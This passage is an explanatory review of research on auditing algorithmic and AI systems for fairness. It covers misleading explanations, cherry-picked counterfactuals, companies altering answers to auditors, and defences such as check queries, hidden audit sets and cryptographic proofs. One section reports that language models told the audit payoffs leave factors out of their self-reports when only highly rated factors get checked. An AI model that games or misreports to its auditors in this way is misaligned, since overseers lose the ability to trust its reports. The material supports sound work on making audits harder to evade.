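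TikTok labelled 34 percent of one account's recommended videos "You commented on similar videos", although the account had never commented on anything. Many other explanations also didn't match what the accounts had done. Some generic reasons, such as a video's popularity in the user's country, appeared in every explanation, so a user can't learn from them why TikTok chose one popular video over another.

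The test shows that an auditor can't treat TikTok's labels as a record of what influenced the feed. It doesn't reveal the true reasons, since ruling out comments leaves every other signal as a possibility. The 34 percent figure also isn't an error rate for all of TikTok's labels, because the comment label may often be correct for people who do comment. The figure doesn't prove deceit either, since TikTok might, for example, use the same label for several kinds of interaction.

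Solarova and colleagues cite this study as a warning to the auditors hired under the DSA. An auditor who judges a platform's compliance by its explanations may be relying on inaccurate information from the system under audit. Auditors can easily check that a label exists, but that check would not detect a wrong label.

### Biases that nobody suspected

An auditor can also generate explanations directly from the model, using feature attribution or a similar method, but these may not reveal a problem that the auditor has not thought of. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) gave an early demonstration of this with image classifiers in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*.

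Researchers deliberately trained some models to rely on an irrelevant signal. For example, they pasted a hospital's tag onto every hand X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty, so that a model could learn to use the tag instead of the bones. The other signals were a striped pattern and a blurred background. They counted a model as faulty only if adding the signal to other images changed its prediction to the associated category more than 85 percent of the time, and as sound only if this happened less than 10 percent of the time.

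They then tested three kinds of explanation. The first, feature attribution, highlighted the parts of the image that mattered most. The second measured how much the model relied on a concept named by the user, such as a tag. The third listed the training images that had most influenced the answer.

When the researchers knew what to look for, the first two methods could detect the tag and the stripes but were less effective for the blur. When the signal was unknown and absent from the images examined, none of the methods reliably distinguished faulty models from sound ones. Attributions also raised false alarms by highlighting a signal the model did not use.

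The researchers also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, after warning some of them about possible irrelevant signals. No type of explanation helped the unwarned participants detect the faulty models. Among those who were warned, only the method based on named concepts helped, and only for visible signals.

A hiring tool could present the same difficulty if it has learned to favour a CV template that one university gives its students. An auditor who examines only CVs that don't use the template may see sensible explanations about skills and experience, and never learn that the template matters.

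Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations might contain useful information that people fail to see. They also criticised the measures in the earlier study. In one of their tests, a perfect heatmap scored 1.00 on one of these measures and pure noise scored 0.965, so a high score did not mean the explanation was useful.

Cardozo and colleagues replaced the human reader with a classifier. For each of three irrelevant signals, they trained 100 faulty image models and 100 sound ones. The classifier learned from the explanations of 140 of these, then classified each explanation from the other 60 as coming from a faulty or a sound model. Guessing would be right half the time. The table shows how often the classifier was right on one set of simple images.

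| Type of explanation | Small square | Stripe | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap of important pixels | 80% | 83% | 72% |
| Most influential training images | 89% | 88% | 80% |
| Concepts extracted from the model | 72% | 71% | 74% |

The explanations therefore contained traces of the faults. But the classifier had learned from 70 models with the same fault it later had to detect. An auditor examining one company's hiring tool has no such collection, and would need to know which fault to put in the models to build one. The reply shows that better tools might get more out of explanations, but not that an auditor can use them to find a wholly unexpected bias.

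Adebayo and colleagues' advice is still useful. An auditor who suspects a particular signal should examine explanations for inputs that contain it, and for the outcome it is thought to favour. People who know the setting can help list the signals to check. A recruiter, for example, might know about the university's CV template when a data scientist would not.

### Proxies that readers do not recognise

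An explanation can identify the right feature without the reader understanding why it matters. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) tested this with 350 people recruited online in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*. Participants saw profiles of loan applicants and an AI model's prediction of whether each would repay on time, then made their own prediction.

The profiles came from real loans, but the researchers added a gender to each and made women less likely to repay in the data. One version of the model used gender directly, and another used the applicant's university, which could be a women's college and so act as a proxy for gender. Both versions were biased against women. In each set of ten profiles, the model predicted that three of five men and two of five women would repay, an impact ratio of 0.67.

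Some participants also saw a chart of how much each feature had contributed to the prediction. They were more likely to recognise that the model was unfair when the chart included gender, but the chart made no significant difference when it included the university instead.

The charts also made participants' decisions less fair. With either version of the model, people who saw explanations predicted repayment for fewer women than people who saw only the model's predictions. Even those who could see that gender counted against an applicant tended to follow the model more. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues suggest that explanations may have helped people rationalise the predictions instead of questioning them. Participants' accuracy rose, but the researchers had built the link between gender and repayment into the data, so following the model's bias could make participants' predictions more accurate.

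After the first ten profiles, the researchers told everyone that the model failed the four-fifths rule. They also showed some participants in the university groups how strongly each college was associated with women. This second disclosure made participants without charts more likely to call the model unfair, but it did not significantly change the fairness of their decisions. In the university groups that had charts, the disclosures made participants more likely to call the model unfair and also made their decisions fairer. These participants could see that a women's college had lowered an applicant's score and that this was a form of gender bias.

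The study had no group that completed the second set of profiles without disclosure, so practice may account for part of the improvement. The participants were members of the public whose decisions had no consequences, and the researchers had created one unusually clear proxy. A trained auditor might do better, but would probably face subtler proxies. Either way, a report that lists a model's most important features should also state how closely each one is associated with the protected groups.

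### Choosing among true explanations

A company can mislead an auditor without saying anything false. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional lender that refuses a loan to a woman named Alice. It tells her that she would have been approved with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. This is true, but she would also have been approved if she had been a man. The lender claims to prefer explanations that change the fewest features, so by its own rule it should have given her the explanation that changes only her gender.

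Hinns and colleagues call an explanation cherry-picked if it is not the best one available under the company's ranking rule. Most decisions have several valid explanations, so under this definition choosing one of them is not in itself cherry-picking.

The Court of Justice has suggested that a company could explain how different data would have changed the result, which would allow this kind of selection. For most applicants, many different changes would lead to approval. A company could meet the requirement by telling each applicant about one of them, without ever mentioning the change that would embarrass it.

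Hinns and colleagues tested how well an auditor could detect cherry-picking at three levels of access, from seeing only the explanations to seeing the full procedure that produced them. Detection was very difficult at all three. Many programs that search for counterfactuals don't check every possibility, so a different random starting point or a small change in settings can produce a different counterfactual. This ordinary variation often had a larger effect than cherry-picking on the usual measures of quality, such as how many features changed and how realistic the altered case was.

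Suppose honest explanations for similar applicants change from one to four features, depending on the settings. A cherry-picked explanation that changes two features would look normal. Even if the auditor reran the company's program and got the same explanation, that would not show that the company had used those settings all along.

An auditor who already suspects gender bias can avoid this problem by submitting Alice's application again with only the gender changed. Cherry-picking is more dangerous when the auditor can't query the system or doesn't know which feature to suspect.

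A company can also make explanations look fairer than the model they describe. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* concludes that explanations produced after the fact cannot certify that a model is fair.

### Fixing the method and checking the answers

Because cherry-picking is so hard to detect afterwards, Hinns and colleagues want safeguards to focus on standard, reproducible procedures. Before seeing any results, the auditor and the company could agree in writing on the model version, the explanation method, the units for each feature, the rule for ranking explanations and the random starting point. The auditor would then choose which cases to explain.

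In Alice's case, a rule that favours the fewest changes would require the lender to report that her gender affected the decision, if the search found that explanation. If the lender gave another answer, the auditor could rerun the agreed procedure and show the difference. But a fixed rule that suggests only changes applicants can make would always conceal gender bias.

The auditor should also compare explanations with what the system does. The right check depends on what the explanation claims:

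| Claim | How to check it |
|---|---|
| "You commented on similar videos" | Look for comments in the account's history |
| An income €10,000 higher would have led to approval | Submit the application with the higher income |
| Postcode has little influence on loan decisions | Change only the postcode on a sample of applications |
| Replies strongly affect the feed | Run matched accounts that differ only in whether they reply |

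These checks work only if the company gives the auditor the same answers as everyone else. They also use up queries, so an auditor may be tempted to check only the features the company has called important. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows why checking only those features rewards incomplete reports.

Researchers studied language models that answer a question and then rate how much each part of the input influenced the answer, from 0 to 1. In one example, a model has to say who is more likely to be hired, a white man who arrives on time and has three years of experience or a Black woman who arrives five minutes late and has five years of experience. The model picks the man and rates the influence of identity at 0.1 and that of the job's requirements at 0.9.

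The auditor checks a rating by replacing that part of the input and counting how often the answer changes. In the example, changing the man's race and gender makes no difference, so the true influence of identity is 0. Removing the requirement for punctuality reverses the answer, so the true influence of the job's requirements is 1. The penalty for each rating that the auditor checks is

penalty = (reported influence − measured influence)².

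If the auditor chooses what to check without looking at the ratings, an honest report has the lowest expected penalty. It may no longer have the lowest if the auditor is more likely to check factors with high ratings. Suppose a factor has a true influence of 0.5, and the auditor tests it with three replacements. The measured influence varies by chance, so even an honest rating of 0.5 gets an average penalty of 0.5 × 0.5 / 3, or about 0.08. If the report rates the factor at 0, the auditor never checks it and the penalty is zero.

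Now suppose the auditor checks every factor with a probability of 40 percent, whatever the report says. The honest rating has an expected penalty of 0.4 × 0.083, or 0.03. A rating of 0 has an expected penalty of 0.4 × (0.25 + 0.083), or 0.13, so leaving out the factor is no longer an advantage.

Zhang and colleagues found that a bonus for each reported factor creates the opposite problem by rewarding reports that exaggerate unimportant factors. They recommend using part of the budget for checks that don't depend on the report and the rest to follow up its claims. When they told five commercial language models what the payoffs were, changing the audit rule switched the models almost completely between leaving factors out and reporting them truthfully.

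Companies don't receive these numerical penalties, and the experiment does not show how they would respond to an audit. But the same reasoning applies to a lender that says its model relies mainly on income and debt. If the model has ten other features, including postcode, an auditor who can test 1,000 pairs of applications could use 800 to test income and debt and 20 to test each of the others. If postcode changed the decision in 10 percent of pairs, the auditor would have an 88 percent chance of seeing this at least once. If it changed only 1 percent, the chance would be 18 percent, so rare effects need a larger share of the pairs.

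### Whether people use the information well

Even accurate information about bias is useful only if readers can interpret it. Seventy personnel staff and job seekers tried FairAware, a fairness dashboard built by Verheyden and colleagues. When asked to name the most disadvantaged group for a trait of their choice, 42 answered correctly, 14 gave unclear answers, such as "gender" when the answer was "women", and 14 were wrong.

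People who spent longer on the task were more likely to succeed. Scores on a test of how the dashboard and its measures worked did not predict success, probably because the dashboard displayed the worst-scoring groups prominently. A person could find the answer without knowing what the measures meant. That may be enough to notice a problem, but deciding which measure a company should use requires more understanding.

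Participants were also poor judges of their own understanding. Those already familiar with fairness measures felt they understood the dashboard better, but familiarity had little relation to their test scores. Personnel staff did no better than job seekers. One page was meant to help people investigate the cause of a bias by showing how traits such as gender and work experience were related. Only ten participants used it for that task. Seven called it the most helpful page, but only two of them had used it when asked to find a cause.

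Verheyden and colleagues suggest adding short quiz questions to such tools, so that users discover their misunderstandings before making important decisions. Their participants had one session of about an hour, worked with invented data and faced no consequences for mistakes. People who used the dashboard regularly at work might learn more.

A second experiment tested whether information about bias makes people's decisions fairer. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), Daish, Dix and colleagues asked 48 Americans without legal expertise to grant or deny parole to fictional candidates. The researchers based the profiles on real criminal records, which they copied across ethnic groups and sexes so that each group was equally likely to reoffend.

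Each participant made some decisions alone, some with advice from an AI system, and some with both the advice and a chart showing how biased the system was and against whom. The researchers simulated the advice and the charts, and made the advice right exactly half the time in every group, so following it would not make anyone more accurate. Each gap in the table is the average difference, in percentage points, between a participant's parole denial rates for two groups.

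| | Alone | With AI advice | With advice and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Gap between ethnic groups | 27.1 | 18.8 | 14.4 |
| Gap between sexes | 22.9 | 18.8 | 11.7 |
| Average gap from tossing a coin | 27.3 | 19.6 | 14.0 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 59% | 60% |
| Usability score out of 100 | 76 | 73 | 65 |

Daish and colleagues concluded that the charts made decisions fairer because the gaps between ethnic groups were significantly smaller than when people decided alone. A simpler explanation is the number of decisions each participant made. A participant who made eight decisions saw only four candidates from each group, so one extra denial changed that group's rate by 25 percentage points. The researchers also ignored the direction of each gap, so chance differences could not cancel out.

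The coin-toss row shows the average gap for someone who decided every case at random, without bias. This gap falls almost exactly as the measured gaps do, so participants may have been no fairer with the charts than without them. Daish and colleagues reported that a simulation before the study had found no significant effect from the unequal numbers of decisions, but the close match is a strong reason to doubt that the charts caused the improvement.

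The charts made the system harder to use and did not significantly reduce how often people agreed with the AI's advice, which fell from 59 to 57 percent. Participants correctly identified the amount of bias in a chart 65 percent of the time and its direction 60 percent of the time.

A better test would have each person make the same number of decisions in every condition and use advice from a model that is actually biased. The loan experiment did both, and explanations alone made its participants' decisions less fair.

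## Protecting an audit from selective answers

A company can distort its system's answers to an auditor as well as its explanations. If it recognises an auditor's queries, it can answer them favourably and leave its system unchanged for users. Recognising them is often easy, because regulators usually announce their audits and may have to send queries through an interface that the company built for them.

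Godinot and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters investigation of Meta's public advertisement library. Reuters reported that Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scams, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the fraudulent advertisements it found. This removed real scams, but the regulators could no longer tell from their searches how common scams were on Meta's platforms.

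### Two changed answers in 400

Suppose an auditor allows a hiring tool a demographic parity gap of up to 5 percentage points and tests it on 400 applications, half from men and half from women. Honest answers would show that the tool selects 20 percent of the men and 14 percent of the women, a gap of 6 points. Godinot and colleagues prove that to pass, the company must change at least this many answers:

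(true gap − permitted gap) × number of people in the smaller group.

In this example, 0.01 × 200 = 2 changed answers are enough. Reporting two rejected women as selected raises the women's selection rate from 14 to 15 percent, and the tool passes. Unbalanced samples are even easier to manipulate. If only 40 of the 400 applications came from women, one changed answer would move their rate by 2.5 percentage points.

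The auditor is unlikely to notice altered answers by studying them. When Goyal and colleagues gave their automated auditor only yes/no decisions, it detected altered decisions no better than chance.

### Check queries

An auditor can include some queries whose true answers they already know, which Godinot and colleagues call canaries. For example, the auditor might have submitted the same applications through the employer's public website a week earlier. If the company's answer to a canary differs from the known one, the auditor has evidence that the company altered its answers.

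The probability of catching a company this way is

1 − (1 − qm/n)ᵏ,

where n is the number of queries in the audit, m is the number of answers the company changes, k is the number of check queries, and q is the probability that the company fails to recognise a check query. The fraction m/n is the chance that any given answer is a changed one. Multiplying by q allows for check queries that the company spots and answers truthfully.

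With 400 queries, 50 unrecognisable check queries (q = 1) and two changed answers, the probability of detecting an alteration is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or about 22 percent. With forty changed answers, it is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5 percent. Check queries therefore expose large-scale alteration well but would probably miss the two changes that were enough to pass. To catch those reliably, the auditor would need to know the true answers to most of the 400 queries, which would make querying the company largely unnecessary.

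The formula also treats any mismatch as proof of dishonesty. That is reasonable for a tool that always gives the same answer to the same application, but a personalized feed can differ between two visits even when the platform is honest. Godinot and colleagues suggest that auditors could also pay people to label the check queries. A mismatch with those labels is weaker evidence, because the model might simply have made an error.

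### Hiding the audit set

Since detection depends on how many answers the company changes, Godinot and colleagues designed a procedure that makes a dishonest company change more of them. It hides the audit set inside a larger set of queries:

1. The auditor and the company agree on a large set of candidate queries, say 2,000 applications from 1,000 men and 1,000 women. Either side can propose applications and ask for additions or deletions.
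2. The company runs its model on all 2,000 and stores the answers in a table. It sends the auditor a digest, a short code calculated from the table, which lets the auditor detect any later change to the answers.
3. The auditor chooses 400 of the applications at random, adds some check queries from the same 2,000, and retrieves the answers without revealing which ones they are.
4. The auditor calculates the gap from the 400 answers and compares the check queries with their known answers.

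The third step uses a cryptographic technique called private information retrieval. The auditor sends an encrypted list with a 1 at the position of the answer it wants and a 0 everywhere else. The company's server multiplies its table by this list without decrypting the list, and only the auditor can decrypt the result. In tests, each retrieval from a 1 GiB table took about 0.12 seconds, and 2,000 yes/no answers need far less space than that.

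A larger set helps only because the company cannot predict the gap that a random sample will show. The gap among a random 400 applicants can easily be 3 or 4 points wider or narrower than the gap among all 2,000, so a company that aims for exactly 5 points will fail about half the time. To pass more reliably, it has to aim lower and change more answers. Size alone doesn't increase the share of answers it must change, since bringing the gap among all 2,000 down from 6 to 5 points takes ten changes, the same share as two in 400.

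| What the company does | Answers changed | Chance that 50 check queries catch it | Chance of failing the fairness test anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the 400 queries and cuts their gap to 5 points | 2 of 400 | 22% | None |
| Cuts the gap among all 2,000 to 5 points | 10 of 2,000 | 22% | About 50% |
| Cuts the gap among all 2,000 to zero | 60 of 2,000 | 78% | About 15% |

The last row also shows that honest companies can fail this test. A tool with no gap would fail about 15 percent of the time, because 400 applications are too few to measure a gap reliably to within 5 points.

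Godinot and colleagues applied their formulas to seven comparisons between groups, using data on credit card customers, criminal defendants and online hate speech. They assumed the company wanted to hide half its gap. With 50 check queries, hiding the audit set raised the probability of detection from 68 to 90 percent for the racial gap among defendants, and from 20 to 36 percent for the gender gap among card customers. In the hate-speech data, where the smallest group made up 8 percent of the cases and the gap was under 1 point, the probability rose only from 1.5 to 2.8 percent.

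Detection roughly doubled in most of these comparisons, but this partly reflects the choice to hide half the gap. In all seven, the permitted gap was too small to leave the company a safe margin, so in the calculation it erases the whole gap, which requires changing twice as large a share of answers as hiding half. A company that accepted a higher risk of failing would change fewer answers.

The company has to cooperate by agreeing on the candidates, labelling all of them and running the retrieval software, but it doesn't have to change its model or reveal more answers than in an ordinary audit. A regulator could require this cooperation, but a journalist could not. The company also knows all 2,000 candidates, so it could still treat the whole set more favourably than it treats real applicants. The auditor can guard against this by using the check queries and choosing candidates who resemble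 real applicants. Letting the auditor send its own encrypted queries would remove the need for a shared list, but running a model on encrypted data is still slow and often requires changes to the model.

### Other ways to protect the evidence

| Defence | What it can show | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced tests through ordinary accounts | Whether the audit interface gives the same answers that users get | The company can't identify the auditor's accounts |
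| A sample that the auditor draws after the company has fixed its model | That the result holds for similar new cases, within a margin of error | The auditor can get enough realistic cases, and the company keeps using that model |
| A cryptographic proof | That the company calculated the gap correctly with the model it fixed | The cases are representative, and the company did not fit the model to them |
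| Several auditors who check one another | That a few dishonest auditors did not decide the result | The company answers auditors as it answers users, and dishonest auditors do not coordinate |

Testing through ordinary accounts gives the auditor a second source. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) prove in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* that an auditor with only the official interface cannot detect alterations that bring the results within the limit, however many queries it sends. They therefore compare some of the official answers with what ordinary users see.

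The two sources rarely match perfectly. An official interface for a hiring tool might have a field for gender, while the public application form has only a name. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues guess gender from first names, which is right 94.2 percent of the time in their data. Even an honest company would therefore produce about seven mismatches in 127 comparisons, so the auditor flags a company only if it has clearly more than that.

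Cross-checking was tested on a simulated company whose income model gave women favourable predictions at 0.24 times the rate for men. To appear to meet the four-fifths rule, the company had to change its answers for 32 percent of the women it had rejected. An auditor with a budget of 750 queries detected the deception 70 percent of the time by cross-checking 127, and every time by cross-checking about 340. Each query the auditor uses for cross-checking leaves one fewer for measuring the gap between women and men.

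The auditor must measure the error rate of the name guesses from outside sources, such as a census, because a company that supplied the figure could overstate it to explain away the extra mismatches. A mismatch also doesn't prove intent. Researchers found discrepancies between TikTok's official data interface and its public site during the 2024 European elections, and interface faults can cause such discrepancies.

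#### Proving a calculation without revealing the model

A company that refuses to show anyone its model can use a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces an auditor that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. For a fairness audit, the company first publishes a commitment, a code that reveals nothing about the model but ties the company to it. It then sends the fairness gap it calculated on a set of cases, with a proof that the committed model produced that gap. The auditor can check the proof and doesn't have to trust the company's calculation.

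*ZK-SR117* (2026) tested such proofs on 32,768 records of real American mortgage applications. It split the records into 32 batches and produced a proof for each in under 4 seconds. The combined gap was within 0.29 percentage points of the true value. The design also includes random sampling to stop a bank from choosing convenient records, but the paper did not evaluate how well this works against a dishonest bank.

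A valid proof covers only the cases in it. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, examined nine published schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable to a company that knows the audit cases in advance or controls the training data. In their experiments, models with almost no gap on the audit cases had nearly the largest possible gap on new ones, even though the proofs were sound.

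For audits of accuracy and group fairness, Luck and colleagues recommend that the company first commit to its model, the auditor then draw fresh cases, and the company then prove its result on them. Because the model is fixed before the auditor draws the sample, the company can't tailor the model to the sample or choose a sample that suits the model.

This order also lets the auditor calculate a guarantee about cases outside the sample. Suppose the auditor wants a model to make mistakes in at most 5 percent of cases, tests it on 10,000 fresh ones, and passes it if the measured error is no more than 7 percent. Luck and colleagues calculate that a model whose true error exceeds 9 percent would pass less than one time in 1,000. With 40,000 cases, the auditor could lower the limit on measured error from 7 to 6 percent and the limit on true error from 9 to 7 percent. An auditor who reuses old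 cases loses the guarantee because the company may have seen them.

Some proofs also cover training. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) describes a method in which the company proves that it trained the committed model on a committed dataset. Auditors can then request calculations on either. For example, an auditor could check how many women were in the training data without seeing anyone's record. But the method can't show that the data are genuine, and it reveals the model's architecture.

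*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) reports that such proofs still require too much computation for language models with tens of billions of parameters. It proposes running the model inside secure hardware that can certify what software it ran. The auditor then has to trust the hardware's manufacturer instead of relying on mathematics alone.

#### Auditors who check one another

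One auditor may have too few realistic queries to test a system properly. Several auditors, such as hospitals or employers, could pool their results, but one of them might secretly be working for the company being audited. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this situation. The auditors keep their queries private, which may contain patient records or job applications, and share only how many queries they sent about each group and how many got a favourable answer.

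Adding up these counts gives the same gap that one auditor would find with all the queries. But a dishonest auditor can invent its counts, and comparing them with the other auditors' counts won't necessarily expose it, because honest auditors' counts also differ. For example, a hospital for elderly patients will get different results from a children's hospital.

Biswas and colleagues instead compare each auditor with its own past reports. An honest auditor keeps drawing from the same pool of queries, so its rates stay fairly steady from round to round, while a dishonest one has to keep adjusting its figures to cancel out the others'. Each new report gets a weight of

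1 / (1 + S)²,

where S is the number of standard deviations between the report and what the auditor's history predicts, up to a maximum of 8. Suppose an auditor has consistently found that a tool selects 14 percent of women. In its next 150 queries about women, it would expect 21 selections. If it reports 60, that is about nine standard deviations too many, and the report gets a weight of 1/81, or about 1 percent.

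They tested the method on a language model that guessed people's occupations from short biographies, with 20 honest auditors and between 1 and 19 dishonest ones. The dishonest auditors made an unfair model pass as fair in 97 percent of runs without the defence and 3 percent with it. The defence failed only in the comparison with the smallest true gap, 6.3 points against a permitted 5, where a small shift was enough to change the verdict.

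The method needs someone to approve the auditors and confirm their identities, or one dishonest party could join under many names. It also does not stop a company from altering its answers to every auditor. The auditors would then agree on the wrong result, so they would still need check queries or tests through ordinary accounts.

### What an audit guarantees after it ends

Even if a company answers every query honestly, it can change its system the next day. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much worse the system could become without contradicting the audit. They assume that the company may replace its model with any other, as long as the new one gives the same answers on the audited cases. A company bent on the largest possible gap can then always increase it by at least

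(N − B) / s,

or zero if this is negative. B is the number of cases the auditor tested, s is the size of the larger group, and N is the number of people whose decisions would widen the gap if the company reversed them.

The earlier hiring tool selected 100 of 500 men and 70 of 500 women, a gap of 6 percentage points. The company could widen the gap by selecting the 400 rejected men and rejecting the 70 selected women, so N is 470. If the auditor tested 100 of these 470 people, the gap could still grow by (470 − 100) / 500, or 74 percentage points, to 80. The auditor would have to test all 470 to rule out any increase.

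A real auditor would do worse, because an audit sample should also show what the tool's gap is now. A random 100 of the 1,000 applicants would include only about 47 of the 470, and the gap could then grow by about 85 points. Verma and colleagues derive a second bound for auditors whose sample must estimate the current gap to within a set tolerance. If the sample has equal numbers from two groups of equal size, the bound is

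(N − (B / 2) × (1 + t)) / s,

where t is the current gap plus the tolerance. With a tolerance of 4 points, t is 0.10, and 100 tests leave room for an increase of 83 points. Making the sample more representative makes the measurement more useful but protects fewer of the decisions that a dishonest company would most like to change.

These figures describe the worst case, in which the company wants the widest possible gap and its new model is flexible enough to memorise every audited case. When Verma and colleagues searched for the most biased logistic regression models and small neural networks that still agreed with the audit, the increases were consistently smaller than the bounds. For logistic regression on data about criminal defendants, testing about 50 cases was enough to keep the increase very low. This result may not apply to large modern models, which could memorise far more cases.

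The bounds also assume that the company knows which cases the auditor tested. If the auditor had hidden those cases among 2,000 candidates, the company would have to keep its answers to all 2,000 unchanged to be sure of not contradicting the audit. Hiding the cases can therefore help even after the audit, provided the auditor might repeat the queries.

Verma and colleagues analyse a single audit and name repeated audits and continuous monitoring as the next steps. Repeated audits are useful even when the audited company is honest, because its system can change. Meta, for example, made emergency changes to Facebook's ranking in the middle of a study. Even if every audit catches every fault, a problem that starts at a random time goes undiscovered for six months on average with yearly audits, and for about six weeks with quarterly ones.

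Repeated audits should use fresh cases, since a company can pass an old test again by repeating its saved answers, and they should be unannounced where possible. If a company has switched to a biased model and each new audit has a 40 percent chance of detecting it, four independent audits would detect it with probability 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87 percent. False alarms accumulate too. If each audit has a 5 percent chance of wrongly flagging a sound system, four independent audits have about a 19 percent chance of flagging it at least once, so the auditor should follow up a flag with a larger test before reporting a breach.

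Cryptographic proofs could cover the time between audits. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) describes a system called OATH, in which a company commits to a model and proves that it is fair on a set of cases. Further checks while the model is in use show that it is answering the vast majority of customers' queries and that it is also fair to those customers. This would expose a company that used one model for the audit and another for the public. But the checks must continue for as long as the system is in use, and the company would need a new certificate whenever it updated the model. For a feed whose model changes every day, unannounced tests with fresh accounts are easier to arrange.
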